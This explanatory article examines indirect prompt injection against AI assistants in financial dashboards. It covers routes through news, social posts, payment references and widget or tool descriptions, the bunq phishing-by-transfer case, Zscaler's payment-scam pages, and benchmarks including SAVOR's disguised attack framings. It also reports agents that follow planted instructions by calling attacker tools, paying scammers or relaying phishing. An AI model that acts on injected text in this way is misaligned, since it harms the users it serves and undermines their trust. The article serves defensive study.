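# Prompt injection through widgets and third-party data in AI-assisted financial dashboards

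## Financial dashboards with an AI assistant, and what prompt injection is

A financial dashboard shows an investor prices, news, company filings and other datasets on one screen, in panels usually called widgets. Many dashboards now include an assistant that answers questions about the widgets and can fetch more data to do so. The assistant consists of a large language model (a program trained to continue text) and surrounding software. To answer, the model has to read what the widgets contain, and much of that is third-party data, written by people whom neither the user nor the dashboard's operator knows. Prompt injection is writing text intended to make a model that reads it do something its user or operator does not want. A sentence planted in a news item or a forum post can therefore affect the advice an investor receives.

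### Widgets and how the assistant finds them

OpenBB Workspace is a dashboard product for investment research, and its developers have published a good deal about how its AI assistant, the OpenBB Copilot, works. According to OpenBB's *Overview*, a widget has a data source, metadata, a visual presentation and parameters. The data source can be a live feed, a database, a firm's own data or an uploaded file. The metadata consists of a title, a description, a category, a sub-category and a note of where the data comes from. The parameters are adjustable settings, such as a date range or a ticker (a stock's short trading code).

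The assistant queries the dataset behind a widget and can change the query's parameters, so it can read more than the screen displays. A news panel might show ten headlines while the query behind it returns a month of full articles.

A workspace can hold thousands of widgets, too many to give the model at once. *How function-calling and context-aware AI shapes OpenBB*, by OpenBB's founder, Lopes (2025), describes how the Copilot narrows them down. The software converts each widget's metadata into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and compares it with the user's question. A question about a company's recent news therefore brings up widgets described as company news. This step uses only what the widget's author wrote about the data, not the data itself.

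When several sources could serve, the Copilot follows an order of priority, which OpenBB's *Context Management* sets out. First comes anything the user has named explicitly. After that come:

- "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions
- tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside services
- files the user has attached
- all widgets on the current dashboard, including those on tabs the user is not looking at
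- the conversation so far
- every other widget in the workspace, if the user has switched on global data
- web search, if the user has switched that on

Web search then starts automatically whenever the workspace data cannot fully answer the question. Lopes compares an earlier, shorter version of this order to an analyst who reads the document in front of them, then looks over the desk, then checks the shared drive. The order is based on relevance, not trust, so a user-selected widget full of forum posts comes before an audited filing elsewhere in the workspace.

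Other firms have built very similar assistants. After the asset manager BlackRock presented its Aladdin Copilot at a conference, Lopes described it in *The $10 trillion OpenBB Copilot validation* as a sidebar assistant that queries dashboard data and draws on a "plugin registry" in place of OpenBB's widgets. This account comes from a competitor with an interest in showing a resemblance, but the design it describes is ordinary.

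### One question, from the analyst to the answer

Suppose an analyst at an investment fund that owns shares in a shipping company asks the assistant whether to reduce the holding. The dashboard has four widgets: a table of the share's prices, a news feed, a commercial vendor's dataset on the shipping sector, and a panel that tracks social media sentiment about the company. Requests like this are common enough to appear in product manuals. *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American broker Robinhood, suggests asking an agent to look at news, social sentiment and recent quotes and build the case for and against a stock.

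When the analyst submits the question, Workspace sends the assistant the conversation and a list of widgets. An agent modeled on OpenBB's *Interact with dashboard* receives the widgets in two groups, those the user has selected and the others on the dashboard. The list gives each widget's name, type and current parameter values, but not yet its data.

To get the contents, the model makes a tool call, a short structured message that names a widget and the parameter values it needs, and ordinary software carries out the request. According to PyPI's *openbb pydantic ai*, the page of a software package for building such agents, every widget is a tool of this kind, and the agent waits for Workspace to return the data before it resumes. The model can also change the parameters. In one of Lopes's examples, a user has Apple news on the screen and asks about Palantir, and the Copilot replaces the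 ticker and the dates itself. For tables, OpenBB describes a component that translates the question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The Copilot can also use one widget's output as the input to another, so text from the news feed may influence which data the model requests next.

The returned data then has to reach the model. OpenBB's *Parse widget data* includes a short example program, written for firms that build their own agents, in which the whole assembly is visible:

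1. The program writes a system instruction, a single sentence telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant.
2. It adds the user's question.
3. It goes through the widget data item by item, turns each item into plain text and joins the pieces with line breaks.
4. It attaches the result to the end of the user's own message, under the heading "Context:", and sends everything to the model in one request.

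The Copilot's own code may arrange the parts differently, but any such assistant has to do some assembly like this. The model can use only what is in its context, which is all the text it reads when producing an answer.

The context now holds the operator's instruction, the analyst's question, rows of prices, news articles, the vendor's figures with their notes, and posts by strangers, all in one run of text. The model reads it and writes an answer, such as a recommendation to keep the shares. The Copilot adds citations that link back to the widgets so the analyst can trace a claim to its source, but a planted news item can be traced in the same way as a genuine one.

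### Why nothing enforces a line between instructions and data

Before the model processes the context, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes each next token of its answer from all the tokens before it. Developers use special markers to show where the system instruction, the user's message or a tool's result begins, but these markers are also tokens in the same sequence. During training, the model learns to give more weight to instructions behind some markers than behind others. It mostly does so, but this is only a learned tendency, and no component checks whether the model has treated a sentence from the news feed as a command. A heading such as "Context:" is a weaker cue than a special marker because it is plain text that any item in the data could imitate.

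Prompt injection resembles an earlier attack on databases called SQL injection. If a careless program pastes a website visitor's input into an SQL command, the visitor can add commands of their own. The fix was to send the command and the input to the database separately, so that the database treats the input as data whatever it contains. The language models behind these assistants have no separate channel for data.

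Training can strengthen the tendency. OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy research works towards models that distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. Even so, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls resistance to these attacks a "hard, open problem".

Finance adds another difficulty that better labelling would not remove, because the data is supposed to change the answer. If the shipping company has lost its largest customer, the recommendation should shift towards selling. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) makes this point about systems that trade on news. These systems are in effect instructed to treat news as evidence and act on it, so a plausible fabrication can steer them without breaking any rules. All of this applies to any assistant that gives retrieved text to a language model, not just OpenBB.

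### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Riley Goodside had already shown publicly that a user's input could make a GPT-3 application ignore its developer's instructions. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the model later retrieves, without ever interacting with the model directly.

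In direct prompt injection, the person typing is the attacker, and the target is the operator's instructions. This is a minor worry on a dashboard, where the analyst at the keyboard wants good advice. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in data that a model will later read, so that the model departs from what its user wants. The analyst is then the victim. OpenAI uses "prompt injection" only for this second kind, which it defines as the work of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. One of its examples is an apartment listing with hidden text that gets an assistant to recommend that apartment whatever the user asked for. Hidden text in a dashboard's data could promote a share in the same way. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not seen significant use of the technique by attackers, though it expected them to put serious effort into it.

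The planted text can work in two ways. It can give the model an instruction, such as to recommend selling, or it can misstate a fact on which the model relies, such as by claiming that a port authority has detained the company's ships. Wang and Saxena call the second "information injection" and classify it separately from prompt injection because it changes the model's evidence rather than its instructions. In their comparison, direct injection requires access to the prompt and injection through tools requires control of a tool's output, while false information requires only a public post that the system's news pipeline will pick up.

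### Attack success rate

Researchers report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the stated goal. For trading systems the goal is often a changed decision. Wang and Saxena run the system once on clean data and record its decision, d₀. They then add the attack text, run the system R times and compare each new decision dᵣ with the first:

ASR = (number of attacked runs in which dᵣ ≠ d₀) ÷ R

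A decision is an action (buy, sell or hold) and a number of shares. The main experiments use R = 10, so if seven decisions change, the ASR is 70% for that attack text on that stock.

The definition can overstate an attack's success. It counts any change, on the argument that an attacker can profit from a flip in either direction, for example by betting on a fall before fake bad news makes the system sell. But a move from buying 100 shares to buying 90 scores the same as a move from buying to selling. The clean run also uses a temperature of 0, which removes randomness from the model's choice of words, while the attacked runs use 0.1. The formula doesn't correct for changes that this randomness might cause by itself.

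A dashboard assistant answers in prose, so a tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a changed answer. It could be a recommendation that flips from "keep" to "reduce", a wrong figure, or a missing warning. Attack success rates for trading systems are therefore only a rough guide to how often an assistant's advice would change.

### What the assistant is allowed to do

How much harm a steered answer can do depends on what the assistant is authorized to do. A read-only assistant fetches data and writes text, as the Copilot does when it answers a question. Two of the tools that Interactive Brokers (2026) offers inside its own platforms are also read-only: Ask IBKR, which answers questions from a client's account data, and AI News Summaries, which condenses news about the client's holdings. If injected text steers a read-only assistant, the analyst gets a misleading paragraph, but no money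 moves unless the analyst acts on it. Data vendors mostly supply data for assistants to read. OpenBB's MCP connections and Robinhood's "agent apps" both give a model access to outside datasets.

An assistant that edits documents can alter what people read later. OpenBB's *Workspace MCP Tools* describes functions that let an outside agent write to dashboards and create widgets, and spreadsheet assistants can similarly edit workbooks. Users can also save the Copilot's output as a new widget, which becomes part of the dashboard the Copilot consults for the next question, so a wrong figure can outlast the conversation that produced it. The range of such tools may soon widen, because Lopes announced on August 25, 2026 that OpenBB had failed to build a sustainable business and would release its whole product suite under a permissive open-source licence, which will let firms run and modify their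 own versions.

A trading agent places orders itself, so some products that brokers sell as agentic trading are not trading agents. Interactive Brokers (2026) used the term when it connected client accounts to Anthropic's Claude in June, but Claude only drafts instructions, which appear in a separate tab for the client to approve. In July the broker opened the connection to nearly any tool that supports MCP. It kept the approval step, but specified that this applies "in this release".

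In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own agents, which may place orders without the customer's input on each one. An agent can trade only with money in a dedicated account, but it can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, so the arrangement limits trading losses far better than it protects private information. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) covered the late-September launch of agents inside the company's own app, for which customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. These agents ask for approval of each trade by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, but PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reported on October 1 that customers would soon be able to let an agent trade without approval.

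Wang and Saxena count Public.com among the brokers that have followed Robinhood in allowing AI agents. Cohen (2026) reported in late October, in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, that Charles Schwab, by contrast, blocks AI agents that try to log in on a client's behalf.

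## How outside text reaches the assistant

The analyst's four widgets let outsiders put text into the model's context. Reporters and press offices supply the news feed, anyone with an account can post to the social media panel, and part of the vendor's shipping data comes from the ships. The firm adds more routes if it connects a bank account, uploads a document or leaves web search on. An attacker choosing between these routes would consider how much each one costs and how likely someone is to check the text before the model reads it.

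### Who can write to each source

A news feed combines articles that an editor has read, press releases that companies pay a wire service to distribute, and articles that software has collected from other sites. Wire services check who is sending a release but can't vouch for everything in it. If the query returns whole articles, the model may process a last paragraph that no person reads.

Social posts are free to write, and the platforms' spam filters are the main obstacle for an attacker. The analyst may see only a sentiment score or a line on a chart, while the query behind it returns the text of the posts.

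Company filings are the hardest source for an outsider to insert text into. A filer on EDGAR, the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), needs an account and risks prosecution for fraud. But the SEC publishes most filings without reviewing them first, and bidders and large shareholders can also file documents about a company. In May 2015 a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon appeared on EDGAR, and the share price jumped before Avon denied it.

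Vendors collect much of their material from other people, so their datasets can contain text from outsiders even though the firm has a contract with the vendor. For example, ships use a radio system called AIS to broadcast their position and a destination that the crew types in as free text. Early in 2024, ships passing Yemen filled this field with messages such as "all Chinese crew" to deter attackers. The field holds only 20 characters, which leaves little room for an instruction, but many datasets have notes columns with far more space.

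When a dashboard shows bank accounts, outside text can reach the assistant through payment references. Anyone who knows the account number can send one cent with a message attached, and a standard euro transfer allows 140 characters. Banks screen payments for fraud and sanctions, but this screening isn't designed to catch text aimed at a language model.

Users choose which documents to upload, but often someone else wrote them. The lending-technology company FinBox describes a hypothetical borrower who submits a genuine bank statement with one added line of invisible text, an instruction to mark the identity check as passed and pay out the loan. A loan officer would not see the line, but software that extracts the statement's text would pass it to the model.

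Web pages have the same problem. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test using a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from human readers. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary text, including white text on a white background and a block that browsers do not display. The text extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image's alternative text. People viewing the page saw a price of £52 a year, while the model received the same price plus a request to tell the user that the service was free.

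The table shows common arrangements. Products differ, most of all in the last column.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Cost to an attacker | Checks on the way | Does the user see what the model reads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Journalists, companies, sites that the feed collects from | From nothing to the price of a press release | Editors at some outlets; identity checks at wire services | Often only the headline |
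| Social posts | Anyone with an account | Almost nothing | Spam filters and moderation | Often only a score or a sample |
| Company filings | The company, its filing agents, bidders, large shareholders | An account and the risk of prosecution | Identity and format; SEC review is selective and mostly later | Mostly, though filings include machine-readable tags that browsers hide |
| Vendor datasets | The vendor and whoever supplies it | A breach, or access to an upstream source | Contract terms and checks on the numbers | Often a chart without the notes |
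| Payment references | Anyone who knows the account number | As little as one cent | Fraud and sanctions screening | Usually, if the user opens the payment |
| Uploaded documents | The author and anyone who edits the file before upload | Almost nothing | Malware scan; the user's own glance | Not if the file has hidden text |
| Web pages | Site owners, and visitors who can comment | A domain name, or nothing | Search ranking | Rarely; the user sees an answer and a link |
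| Widget and tool descriptions | The provider | A product that someone will connect | Approval at the time of connection | Often only the title |

### Widget and tool descriptions

A widget's title, description and parameter notes enter the system before anyone queries its data. Providers write this text so that the model will act on it. For example, Disclosure Alpha's *OpenBB Workspace*, the setup guide for a third-party product that scores company filings, states that the "quarter" parameter is required for quarterly reports. A model that ignored such a note would send faulty queries. A malicious provider could use the same kind of note to present its widget as the most reliable source on shipping shares and ask the model to query it first.

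A widget's description can also distort how widgets are matched to the user's question, even if it contains no instructions. If a provider fills the description with phrases that investors tend to use, a poor source could rank above a good one. Website owners have used the same trick on search engines for decades.

Researchers call this weakness in MCP "tool poisoning". When an application connects to an MCP server, the server sends the name, description and parameter notes of each of its tools, and the application usually puts them into the model's context. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem with a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents as an extra parameter. The assistant in Cursor, a code editor, followed these instructions. Cursor asked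 the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed too little of it to reveal that it included the files' contents.

Invariant Labs also showed that one tool's description can change how the model uses another, a technique it called "shadowing". In its example, text from a malicious server made the assistant send emails to the attacker's address through a separate, trustworthy email tool. On the analyst's dashboard, an attacker could write in a sentiment widget's description that the prices widget works properly only with a certain date range. The assistant would then answer from genuine prices for a misleading period. It would not have to call the sentiment widget, because the description only needs to be in the context.

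*MCPTox*, a benchmark published in August 2025, tested such descriptions on a larger scale, with 1,312 malicious cases built around the tools of 45 real MCP servers. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most susceptible of the 20 models tested and did what the attacker wanted in 72.8% of cases. Every model refused less than 3% of the time. The models are now old and the tests concerned MCP tools, so the figures show that the route works, but they do not give a success rate for attacks on a current dashboard.

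A provider's server can also offer a harmless description until the user approves it and then replace it, which Invariant Labs called a "rug pull". Ordinary software updates can change descriptions in the same way. Disclosure Alpha supplies its widgets, suggested prompts for the Copilot and an MCP server as one package, and after an upgrade the user clicks "Refresh backend" so that OpenBB reloads the definitions. There is no sign of misuse, but a firm's review of the first version does not cover the updated one. If the provider hosts the server, the descriptions can change without the user clicking anything.

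Citations also don't prove where an answer came from. OpenBB's *Matching widget to MCP tool* explains that when the assistant calls an MCP tool, Workspace can look for a widget configured to match it and attach a citation with the widget's name, description and inputs. The match depends on a server name and a tool identifier in a configuration file, so the citation's reliability depends on the person who wrote that file. The citation's wording may also come from the provider whose data the analyst is trying to check.

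Text in one widget's data can also influence how the model uses other widgets. If an article in the news feed claims that the vendor's shipping figures are out of date, the model might skip them. If the article mentions a subsidiary with its own ticker, the model might look up the subsidiary instead of the parent company. A good assistant should sometimes respond to a relevant article in these ways, so an unexpected query is weak evidence of an attack.

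### Charts the assistant cannot read

The contents of some panels never reach the assistant. A dashboard can embed a chart from another company's website in a frame. The browser displays the chart, but its security rules stop the dashboard's code from reading inside a frame that belongs to another site. Unless the provider also supplies the data by another route, the assistant gets at most the panel's title, description and web address.

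An instruction inside such an embedded chart can't reach the model, although false figures in it can still mislead the analyst. The analyst may also wrongly assume that the assistant has taken the chart into account. A table beside the chart may look just like it and yet send its rows to the model whenever the assistant queries the table, so someone has to check what the dashboard sends.

If the user attaches a screenshot of the dashboard, or an agent operates the browser by looking at the screen, the model can read whatever the browser has drawn, including text inside the frame. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes a page that draws its instructions as an image. The words are absent from the page's text, but some systems recover them through optical character recognition. Agents that read the browser's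 accessibility information, the description of a page that screen readers use, may also be able to read text inside the frame, depending on how their developers built them.

### Planted text has to be retrieved

A post that the assistant never fetches does nothing. For a single question, the chance that planted text steers the answer is

P(steered) = P(retrieved) × P(decision changes, given retrieval)

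The chance that the assistant retrieves an attack text depends on the feed, the query and the ranking, while the chance that the attack then succeeds depends on the text, the model and whatever else is in the context. Wang and Saxena add the attack text to the trading system's input themselves, so their attack success rate mostly measures success after retrieval. Multiplying it by a realistic chance of retrieval can give a much lower overall rate.

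Suppose people write 2,000 posts a day about the shipping company and the sentiment panel's query returns 50 of them at random. One planted post then has a 2.5% chance (50 in 2,000) of being retrieved. If it changes the recommendation 40% of the time when the model reads it, the attacker succeeds on 1% of questions. The table varies these assumptions, and all its numbers are invented.

| What the attacker plants | P(retrieved) | P(decision changes, given retrieval) | P(steered) |
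|---|---|---|---|
| One post, chosen at random | 2.5% | 40% | 1% |
| Twenty such posts | about 40% | 40% | about 16% |
| One post with bought likes, where the query sorts by popularity | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| A web page | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| The description of a connected widget that the model reads every time | 100% | 5% | 5% |

If each of the twenty posts has an independent 2.5% chance of being returned by the query, the chance that the query returns at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰, or about 40%. The calculation also assumes that a second planted post adds nothing once the model has read the first. Web search runs on one question in five, and the web page appears in the results of one search in twenty, so the chance that a question retrieves the page is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%.

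This attacker would gain far more from buying likes than from better wording. The model reads the single random post for only 2.5% of questions, so even wording that changed the recommendation every time would steer no more than that. The weak widget description also steers more answers than the single random post, because the model always reads it. A low rate can still be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which investor is misled. At 0.4%, a page would steer about four answers in every thousand relevant questions.

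### What researchers found on real websites

The open web is the only entry point for which researchers have published large counts of injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches, many of which were tutorials and articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million, across 285 hosts (individual web servers or site names).

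Site operators wrote about 81% of these injections. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 220, less than 2%. Banking sites had comparatively low rates. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were not written for money. After adding results from two more search services, they had 15,387 injections, more than half of which were meant to make the model produce garbage. Thousands more were meant to keep AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, or to detect whether a visitor was a bot. Only 13 were meant to extract data. The group most relevant to dashboards contained 1,521 attempts to improve somebody's reputation, for instance by getting a model to treat one page as the authoritative source.

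The count is a minimum. Common Crawl leaves out most pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. A search for known phrases also can't find false information. For example, an invented report that a port authority has detained the company's ships would contain none of the 4,000 phrases.

How often such text works depends partly on the format in which the model receives it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for the page's full code and 0.2% for the raw server response. Plain text removes the clues in the full code that a passage was hidden or was only a comment. Small models followed the instruction most often, in 8% of plain-text runs.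 The rates for the longer formats are low partly because models failed to produce a usable answer in a fifth to a quarter of those runs, often because the page was too long for them.

OpenBB's example program for agent builders turns widget data into plain text, the format with the highest rate. But converting to plain text also removes some attacks. About 70% of the injections in the full collection were in server headers, comments, metadata and similar places, and an extractor like the one in Saxton's test would drop many of them before they reached the model. If some of the 100 sampled injections were dropped this way, 3.9% understates the risk from those that remained. A summary is also easier to judge than investment advice, where a small shift in emphasis might go unnoticed.

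Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and in April 2026 reported finding mostly pranks, experiments, self-promotion and efforts to keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise may be from a small base. The scan also excluded most social media, where a market manipulator can plant text at the lowest cost.

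### Pages aimed at payments

Security companies have found pages with more obviously financial aims. Unit 42 found a script meant to make an agent buy a subscription, and a fraudulent advertisement with 24 injections meant to get it past an automated reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advertisement checker in actual use. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, described a page with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal and another that directed agents to a donation link. Sewani concluded that every case ends with a real-world action, but the ten write-ups document only planted text, with no victim or payment. The PayPal instruction was in a code comment, so an assistant that reads only extracted text would probably never receive it.

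*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, has the most detailed evidence, including on retrieval. Zscaler found a site that posed as the documentation for a programming library. Its owner had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error would find it. Hidden text and structured data, a format meant for search engines, presented a $3 licence as the way to fix the error. The same operator had ten code repositories linked to similar sites. The names of two suggest an institutional market-data client and a tool for trading digital assets, either of which someone building a financial dashboard might well search for.

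Zscaler tested the site on 26 models, running each as an agent with payment tools and no spending limit in a sandbox without real money. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person.

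The other site in the report imitated DeBank, a dashboard for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text presented the fake address as official and included instructions for models to rank it first. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had only the fake page. An assistant that can compare sources is better protected against this attack, as long as its search returns a reliable one.

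Accounts of these cases tend to become exaggerated as they are repeated. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, reports that Zscaler's two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's own report does not establish any. FinBox does describe a case in which funds moved after xAI's model Grok acted on an attacker's prompt. Unlike a read-only dashboard assistant, that system had the authority to spend, and it let Grok transfer capital without checking whether the command was legitimate.

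## Instructions hidden in data

Suppose an attacker writes a post instructing AI assistants to recommend selling the shipping company's shares, and the post appears in the analyst's social media panel. When the query returns that post, the model receives the analyst's request and the attacker's in the same context and writes one answer. Training makes the model more likely to follow the analyst's request but doesn't guarantee it, and the wording and placement of the attacker's request can weaken that tendency.

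A failed attack may still affect the answer. *InjecAgent* (2024), an early benchmark for agents that use tools, describes some agents that recognised a planted instruction as harmful and refused it, and others that mistook it for ordinary content and passed it on to the user. A dashboard assistant that made this mistake would include the attacker's advice in its summary of what investors are saying.

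Attackers do better if the assistant follows the planted instruction and still answers the analyst's question, because an answer about something else would look broken.

### What makes a model more likely to comply

The oldest attacks try to push the user's request aside. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, list five forms:

- a bare order added to the data
- an order set off by line breaks or other special characters, so that it looks like a new part of the context
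- an order preceded by a demand to disregard earlier instructions
- an order preceded by a false statement that the task is finished, so that it looks like the next task
- all of these combined

In *InjecAgent*, adding a standard override phrase made attacks more successful against most agents but less successful against the one built on Claude 2. With the phrase added, that agent responded more often with words such as "privacy" or "permission". The phrase may have made the attack easier for the model to detect.

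An injected instruction is more likely to work if it resembles part of the user's task, because the model can follow it without abandoning the request. It is also more likely to work if it appears to come from someone with authority. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) built test attacks around four framings that contain no override language: a handoff note from a colleague, a requirement from an outside standard, a system notice about a pending step, and a continuation of earlier work.

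On the analyst's dashboard, an attacker could appeal to an outside standard in the notes column of the vendor's shipping dataset. The vendor uses this column to explain how to read the figures, for instance that the latest month is provisional. The attacker adds a note in the same style, citing an industry reporting rule and asking that assessments of the company leave out contracts cancelled this quarter. The assistant treats the note as guidance on method, ignores the cancellations and recommends keeping the shares. The note doesn't mention AI or a recommendation, and a filter strict enough to block it would probably block some of the vendor's genuine notes too.

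The position of planted text also affects how well it works. In AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, it worked best at the end of a tool's output. OpenBB's example program for agent builders puts the widget data after the user's question, so an instruction in the last widget would be among the last things the model reads before it answers. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test platform with a set of financial tasks, tool descriptions were the most effective route for indirect injection, which adds to the concern about widget descriptions.

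There is less evidence on whether repeating the attack text helps. The software behind Agent Security Bench inserts the text into every tool result except the last, while a benchmark built by Hou and colleagues inserts it only once. Their attacks did about equally well on both. This shows that one copy is enough for an attack to succeed, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of repetition.

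### The two-cent transfer at bunq

The clearest case from a financial product involves the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The security company Blue41 tested the assistant, found the weakness, and published an account on April 29 in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026).

The tester's only action was to send €0.02 to the target's account with an instruction in the transfer's description field. The target then opened the bank's app and asked the assistant to show recent transactions. The assistant fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and passed them to the language model, which followed the instruction. The target saw a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to confirm their identity again.

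This message appeared inside the bank's own app, in an answer to a question the customer had just asked, so it did not have to imitate the bank as a phishing email does. It could also mention real transactions, because the assistant had access to them.

Bunq already had guardrails, software that screens text for attacks. They missed this attack because the description did not look malicious by itself. It did not tell the assistant to ignore earlier instructions, and it resembled ordinary transaction data. In Blue41's illustration, a screening tool catches a crude injection with high confidence, but a carefully written one is hard to distinguish from a normal payment reference. The description became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and account data, and a filter that checks one field at a time doesn't check that combination.

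Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with bunq: keeping transaction descriptions out of the context when a question doesn't need them, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in answers, and monitoring the assistant for unusual output. They write that they and bunq confirmed the mitigations resolved the vulnerability, but they don't say which ones bunq adopted. Readers therefore can't tell whether bunq prevented injection through transaction descriptions in general or only blocked this particular attack.

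Blue41 sells software that monitors how AI assistants behave. In a version of the case study that does not name the bank, Blue41 explains why guardrails are insufficient and then pitches that product. This commercial interest is a reason to be more cautious about the remedy than about the attack, which is simple and fits what other researchers have found. Blue41 demonstrated the attack under controlled conditions and reported no theft from a customer. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but Blue41 gave no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works.

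The attack would also work on a read-only assistant. An attacker could use the same method to make the assistant in the analyst's dashboard display a request to log in to the data vendor again, with a link to a fake page.

### The financial analyst in Agent Security Bench

Agent Security Bench has ten simulated agents, including a financial analyst that gives investment advice and manages portfolios. The analyst has one tool for market data and another for portfolios. The benchmark adds a tool the attacker chooses, such as one that submits loan applications, and ends the other tools' results with an instruction to use it. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

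Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models and averaged the results over all ten agents. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.6% of cases, compared with 72.7% for direct injection. GPT-4o was the most vulnerable to indirect injection, at 62.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close behind at 59.7%. Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest rate, 4.8%, but it also completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them. A low attack success rate can mean that a model is bad at using tools.

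Three defences based on prompt wording made little difference. In the defence experiments, the average rate was 28.0% without protection, 25.0% with markers around the user's request, and 26.3% when the model was told to obey only the user. A reminder after each tool result left the rate unchanged. Newer models have replaced all 13 models tested, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the benchmark.

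Its design inflates the success rates, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) shows with the financial analyst. The software forces the attacker's tool into the agent's workflow, so the agent may call it even if the planted text has no effect. The legitimate tools are also unrealistic. The market data tool returns a statement that it has provided market data, but no prices, so the agent has little real work to continue with.

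Counting every call to the attacker's tool as a success can overstate how often attacks succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 21.7% when any use of the targeted tool counted, but 1.2% when the same recorded runs were checked for whether the agent had also supplied the values the attacker wanted. A separate fault removed 91% of the attack texts before the agent saw them but still counted each as an attempt.

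### SAVOR, an attack that practises beforehand

Hou and colleagues used the benchmark in 2026 to study an attacker who gets only one attempt. Someone who plants text in a news feed usually can't see the assistant's answer and try again. Their method, SAVOR, does its learning in advance:

1. It starts from 1,600 recorded attacks involving 320 attacker tools. One language model examines why the successful texts worked and why the others failed.
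2. The model turns these findings into general strategies for different kinds of agent and goal. Trial attacks with 40 other tools show which strategies work best.
3. SAVOR stores the best strategies and stops learning.
4. For each final test, a second model uses the stored strategies to write one attack text. It gets a single attempt and no feedback.

The final tests used another 40 attacker tools, each paired with five tasks, for 200 cases. Hou and colleagues also built OpenClaw-IPI, a benchmark in which tools run in a working test environment and an attack counts as successful only if the execution record confirms that the agent carried out the attacker's action. It has 60 final test cases and covers finance, legal work and two areas of computer operations. The agents choose their own tools, and their instructions warn them that tool results may contain injections.

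Every agent also had one of two prompt-based defences, either markers around the user's task or an instruction to obey only the user. The table gives the average success rate under the two defences. The fixed template is the combined attack from Agent Security Bench, which uses familiar override language.

| Target model | Agent Security Bench: fixed template | Agent Security Bench: SAVOR | OpenClaw-IPI: fixed template | OpenClaw-IPI: SAVOR |
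|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 80.3% | 41.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.3% | 57.8% | 26.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.0% | 56.5% | 38.3% | 49.2% |

SAVOR also beat the best of seven competing attack methods in every column, by 2.5 to 11.8 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run, so the smallest leads are effectively ties.

SAVOR learned to present the attacker's request as part of the user's task, as one pair of attacks on the financial analyst shows. The user asked for the risks and likely returns of investing in a new sector, and the attacker wanted the agent to use a tool that verifies credit card transactions. The fixed template said the task was complete and told the agent to use only that tool. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified this as an attack and continued its analysis. SAVOR's text described the card checks as part of the due diligence on fraud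 risk in the sector. With the same defence in place, the model accepted this reasoning and called the attacker's tool along with the portfolio tool.

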